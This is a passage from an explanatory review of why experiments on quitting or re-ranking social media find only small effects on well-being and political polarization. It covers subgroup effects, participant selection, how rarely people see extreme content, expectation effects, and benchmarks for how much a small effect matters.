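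Experiments on reducing polarization also find small effects. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies, such as correcting people's false beliefs about the other party. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three-quarters of the effect had disappeared after a week, according to Rovine's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*. Holliday and colleagues then gave repeated treatments to some of more than 5,000 participants, but this did not make the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting. A few repeated treatments are far less exposure than ten years of daily app use, but the result is evidence against the idea that the effects of each exposure simply add up.

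Withdrawal may explain why trials lasting a day or two find less benefit than longer ones, but it does not explain well why benefits are still small after four to six weeks, unless withdrawal from Facebook lasts much longer than people's reports suggest.

### Averages that hide a vulnerable minority

If leaving Facebook improved the mood of one user in ten by 0.6 SD and did nothing for everyone else, the average improvement would be 0.06 SD, which is what the 2020 experiment found. A 0.06 SD improvement for every user would produce the same average, so distinguishing the two cases requires comparing groups of users.

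Young women on Instagram are the best candidate for a vulnerable group. Their mood improved by 0.111 SD when they left the platform. Allcott and colleagues found that this estimate barely changed after adjusting for how much participants used Instagram and how they felt at the start, so young women don't seem to have benefited more just because they were heavier users or less happy. But the comparison was exploratory, and the estimate's confidence interval has an upper bound of about 0.18 SD, which makes a very large average effect on young women unlikely.

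In the 2018 experiment, people who were already unhappy gained more from leaving Facebook than happier people did, but the difference was not significant in the much larger 2020 experiment. The margin of error for a difference between two halves of a sample is about twice the margin for the whole, or roughly 0.06 SD in the 2020 experiment, so that experiment could have missed a modest difference but probably would have detected a large one.

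*Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* offers more support for this explanation, because the distressed young people who cut down on social media improved. But with 220 participants, a simple comparison of two equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.26 standard deviations.

Subgroup comparisons also produce patterns that nobody predicted. In 2020, undecided voters and people without college degrees seemed to gain more than others from leaving Facebook, though both differences just missed statistical significance. From these results alone, a researcher could easily invent a theory about why Facebook is particularly bad for undecided voters.

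The explanation that harm is concentrated in a minority of users has less support for political harms, because subgroup comparisons in the trials of like-minded sources and untrustworthy content detected no effects.

These trials can't rule out severe harm to a small group of users. If social media made 1% of users worse off by one standard deviation, average well-being would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting such harm would require trials of people at particular risk, such as those with eating disorders, but the large trials recruited general samples of adults.

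### Benefits and harms that cancel out

Leaving a platform removes its benefits along with its harms. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* lists access to information, practical help and emotional support among the losses, and notes that people may miss news from offline groups that organize online. If escaping arguments improved mood by 0.10 SD and losing touch with friends worsened it by 0.04 SD, a trial would find a net improvement of 0.06 SD.

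Some results show effects in opposite directions. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, participants' trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

There is less evidence that opposing effects cancel out within mood itself. People who left Facebook in 2018 became slightly less lonely, though not significantly, whereas they should have become lonelier if losing contact with friends did much harm. Loneliness did increase among people who had an extension hide toxic posts from them, which may be a counterexample, but the sample was small.

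Quitting social media removes its benefits along with its harms, and the two can partly offset each other in the measured effect. Someone deciding whether to delete Instagram should care about this overall effect, which includes losing touch with friends. But a designer can try to keep the benefits while removing the harms, so a small overall effect of quitting doesn't show that a better feed would achieve little.

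### Who takes part

The 2018 Facebook estimate covers only people who would leave for less than $102, about 61% of those who received a price offer. The other 39% may gain less from leaving because they value Facebook more, or gain more because they have a stronger habit. The measured gain was 0.09 SD, but the average for everyone would be about 0.055 SD if the other 39% gained nothing and about 0.125 SD if they gained twice as much.

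Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the 2020 experiment completed it. This rate is less worrying than it seems, because people usually ignore invitations to take part in research, and only about 6% of Facebook users who saw this one clicked on it. Participants were more liberal and more active in civic life than other users. Weighting corrects for these differences, but if participants were also more likely to suspect that Facebook was making them unhappy, the estimate would exaggerate the benefit of leaving.

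Gauthier and colleagues excluded people who rarely use X and expect the effects to be smaller among them. Selection could therefore push the estimates in either direction, so it isn't a good general explanation for why they are small.

### Reasons to expect small effects in the first place

People may also see less harmful content than the theory assumes. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on false and extremist posts and finds that most people rarely see them. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites.

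Many of these people were looking for such content. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, while 41% of views of far-right videos came through links on other sites. When researchers trained bots on real people's viewing histories and had them follow YouTube's recommendations, the bots watched less partisan content than the people did. These results are evidence against the idea that ranking pushes ordinary viewers toward the extremes, at least on YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019.

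Scientific American describes a vigorous debate among researchers about how far this goes, including a commentary in *Nature* that calls misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Budak and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mostly from the United States and Western Europe, and that social media could do indirect harm by changing how news organizations behave. Their review concerns false and extremist content. The ordinary partisan anger that Twitter's ranking promoted is much more common, so most users may still encounter it even if they see few extremist videos.

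Even ordinary hostility may be too rare on Facebook for a change of feed to have much effect. Several earlier results allow a rough forecast for the chronological feed in 2020:

1. Under normal ranking, people in the trial of like-minded sources saw about 266 posts a day, of which 3.15%, or about eight, were uncivil.
2. The chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half, or about four posts a day.
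3. On X, moving about 15 hostile posts a day out of sight warmed feelings toward the other party by 2.1 degrees, or 0.14 degrees per post.
4. Four fewer posts would therefore warm feelings by about 0.6 degrees, or roughly 0.02 SD.

The Facebook trial could detect only effects of about 0.032 SD or more. The forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it treats uncivil posts on Facebook as equivalent to hostile posts on X and ignores everything else the chronological feed changed. But it shows that hostile posts can affect readers in the way critics say even when switching off the ranking has no detectable effect.

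People are also hard to persuade. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested whether reading the other side's most partisan outlets makes people more hostile. Participants did not become more negative toward the other party, though they did feel less warmly toward people who disagreed with them on several issues, such as immigration. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* reports that an attempt to change how people took part in political discussions on Reddit had no significant effect on their polarization or political trust. It also notes that even large studies designed to shift political attitudes often fail. Budak and colleagues add that competing messages weaken the effect of any one source, and that most effects on attitudes fade quickly.

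Polarization also has causes that predate social media. If affective polarization in the United States had grown steadily at its average rate since 1978, it would have risen by more than half a standard deviation before Facebook opened in 2004. Americans still get most of their news from television. Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change would require political leaders to behave differently. If social media is one of several causes, removing one platform for a few weeks should have a small effect.

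The results of the large trials are surprising partly because people compare them with weaker evidence. Allcott and colleagues list seven earlier experiments on giving up social media for at least a week, with estimated benefits ranging from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140. The confidence intervals in those experiments were on average more than four times as wide as the interval for Facebook in 2020. Allcott and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect from their own data without using the random assignment, by comparing heavier and lighter users and by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways, and some had the wrong sign.

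### Benefits that people expected

Most of the problems with the trials would make effects look too small, but participants' expectations could make them look too large. Meta raised this objection to Project Mercury. If expectations produced half of the 0.060 SD improvement in 2020, the real benefit would be 0.03 SD, but nobody knows the true share, and it could be all of the improvement.

The trials that left people on the platforms partly test whether people feel better only when they expect to. Stray and colleagues did not tell participants which ranker they had, and wellbeing changed by −0.003 SD, which fits that idea. But users who switched to a chronological feed on X knew about the change, and their wellbeing didn't improve either, so awareness alone doesn't guarantee a reported benefit. People may expect less from a chronological feed than from quitting, or quitting may help while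 reordering posts doesn't.

A better comparison group would help separate these explanations. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, researchers restricted one group's social media and gave the control group an alternative activity, because people told to carry on as usual have little reason to expect any improvement. This gives both groups a reason to expect some benefit, though it can't make their expectations identical.

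### How much a small effect matters

Allcott and colleagues compare the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram with several benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are differences in mood between groups of participants before the experiment, adjusted for other characteristics.

| Comparison | Size |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.04 SD |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.06 SD |
| College graduates compared with other people | 0.09 SD |
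| People earning $50,000 to $100,000 compared with those earning less | 0.16 SD |
| Men compared with women | 0.22 SD |
| Average psychological treatment | 0.27 SD |
| Rise in distress among Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 SD |
| Republicans compared with Democrats | 0.48 SD |

Nine types of psychological treatment had average effects ranging from 0.16 to 0.42 SD across 419 randomized trials. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of the average benefit of these treatments, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Patients usually know they are receiving therapy, just as participants know they have left a platform, so expectations may inflate the measured benefits of both.

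The rise in young people's distress is harder to use as a benchmark. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the effect of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as the rise since 2008. As Allcott and colleagues point out, this does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the rise, because a few weeks away from one app is very different from a generation growing up with it.

Holliday and colleagues report an average treatment effect on polarization of 5.4 points, a natural benchmark for the 2.1-degree effect of moving hostile posts down the feed on X. The benchmark is more than twice as large, but if three-quarters of it disappears within a week, only about 1.4 points remain, less than a ranker would achieve if its 2.1-degree effect lasted.

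Small effects also matter more when they reach many people. Improving everyone's mood by 0.06 SD would raise the average as much as giving 22% of the population a treatment that works as well as the average therapy. It could also noticeably reduce the number of people with serious problems. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people are above the cutoff for needing treatment, which puts the cutoff 1.28 SD above the average. If everyone improves by 0.06 SD, the cutoff is 1.34 SD above the new average, and about 9% of people are above it. In a city of a million adults, about 10,000 fewer people would be above the cutoff, even though the typical resident would hardly notice a difference.

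That calculation assumes that people near the cutoff improve as much as everyone else. The 2020 experiment partly supports this, since people who started in a worse mood gained about as much from leaving Facebook as others did, though the margin of error was wide. But the experiment measured mood with three survey questions, not clinical diagnoses. People might also gain more or less if their whole city left together than if they left individually.
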